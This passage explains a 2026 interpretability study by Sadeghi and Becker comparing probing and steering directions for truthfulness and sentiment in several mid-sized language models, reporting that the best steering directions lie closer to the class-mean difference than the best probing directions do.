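A measurement that predicts steering failures need not predict probe failures, even for the same activations. In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two tools along a continuous family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ

Σ is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along the steering vector μ. As λ shrinks, w turns away from directions in which each class varies widely, and approaches the direction from linear discriminant analysis if there are enough examples to estimate Σ.

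They tested each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector, for truthfulness and sentiment, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering can look better simply because it disrupts the model more, so they adjusted the strength until every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to μ than the best probing directions did. The same was true at the main layer when both tests used the same texts. A probe can gain accuracy by cancelling variation that makes the classes harder to tell apart, but cancelling it does not help move an activation from one class to the other. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their probes from a formula instead of training them, so a standard logistic-regression probe might behave somewhat differently.

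For sentiment, steering with an intermediate direction was 27 to 56% more effective than steering with μ, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. It also depended on the layer and on how the vector was applied. For these two concepts, then, results varied with the direction, text and layer even though the concept stayed the same.
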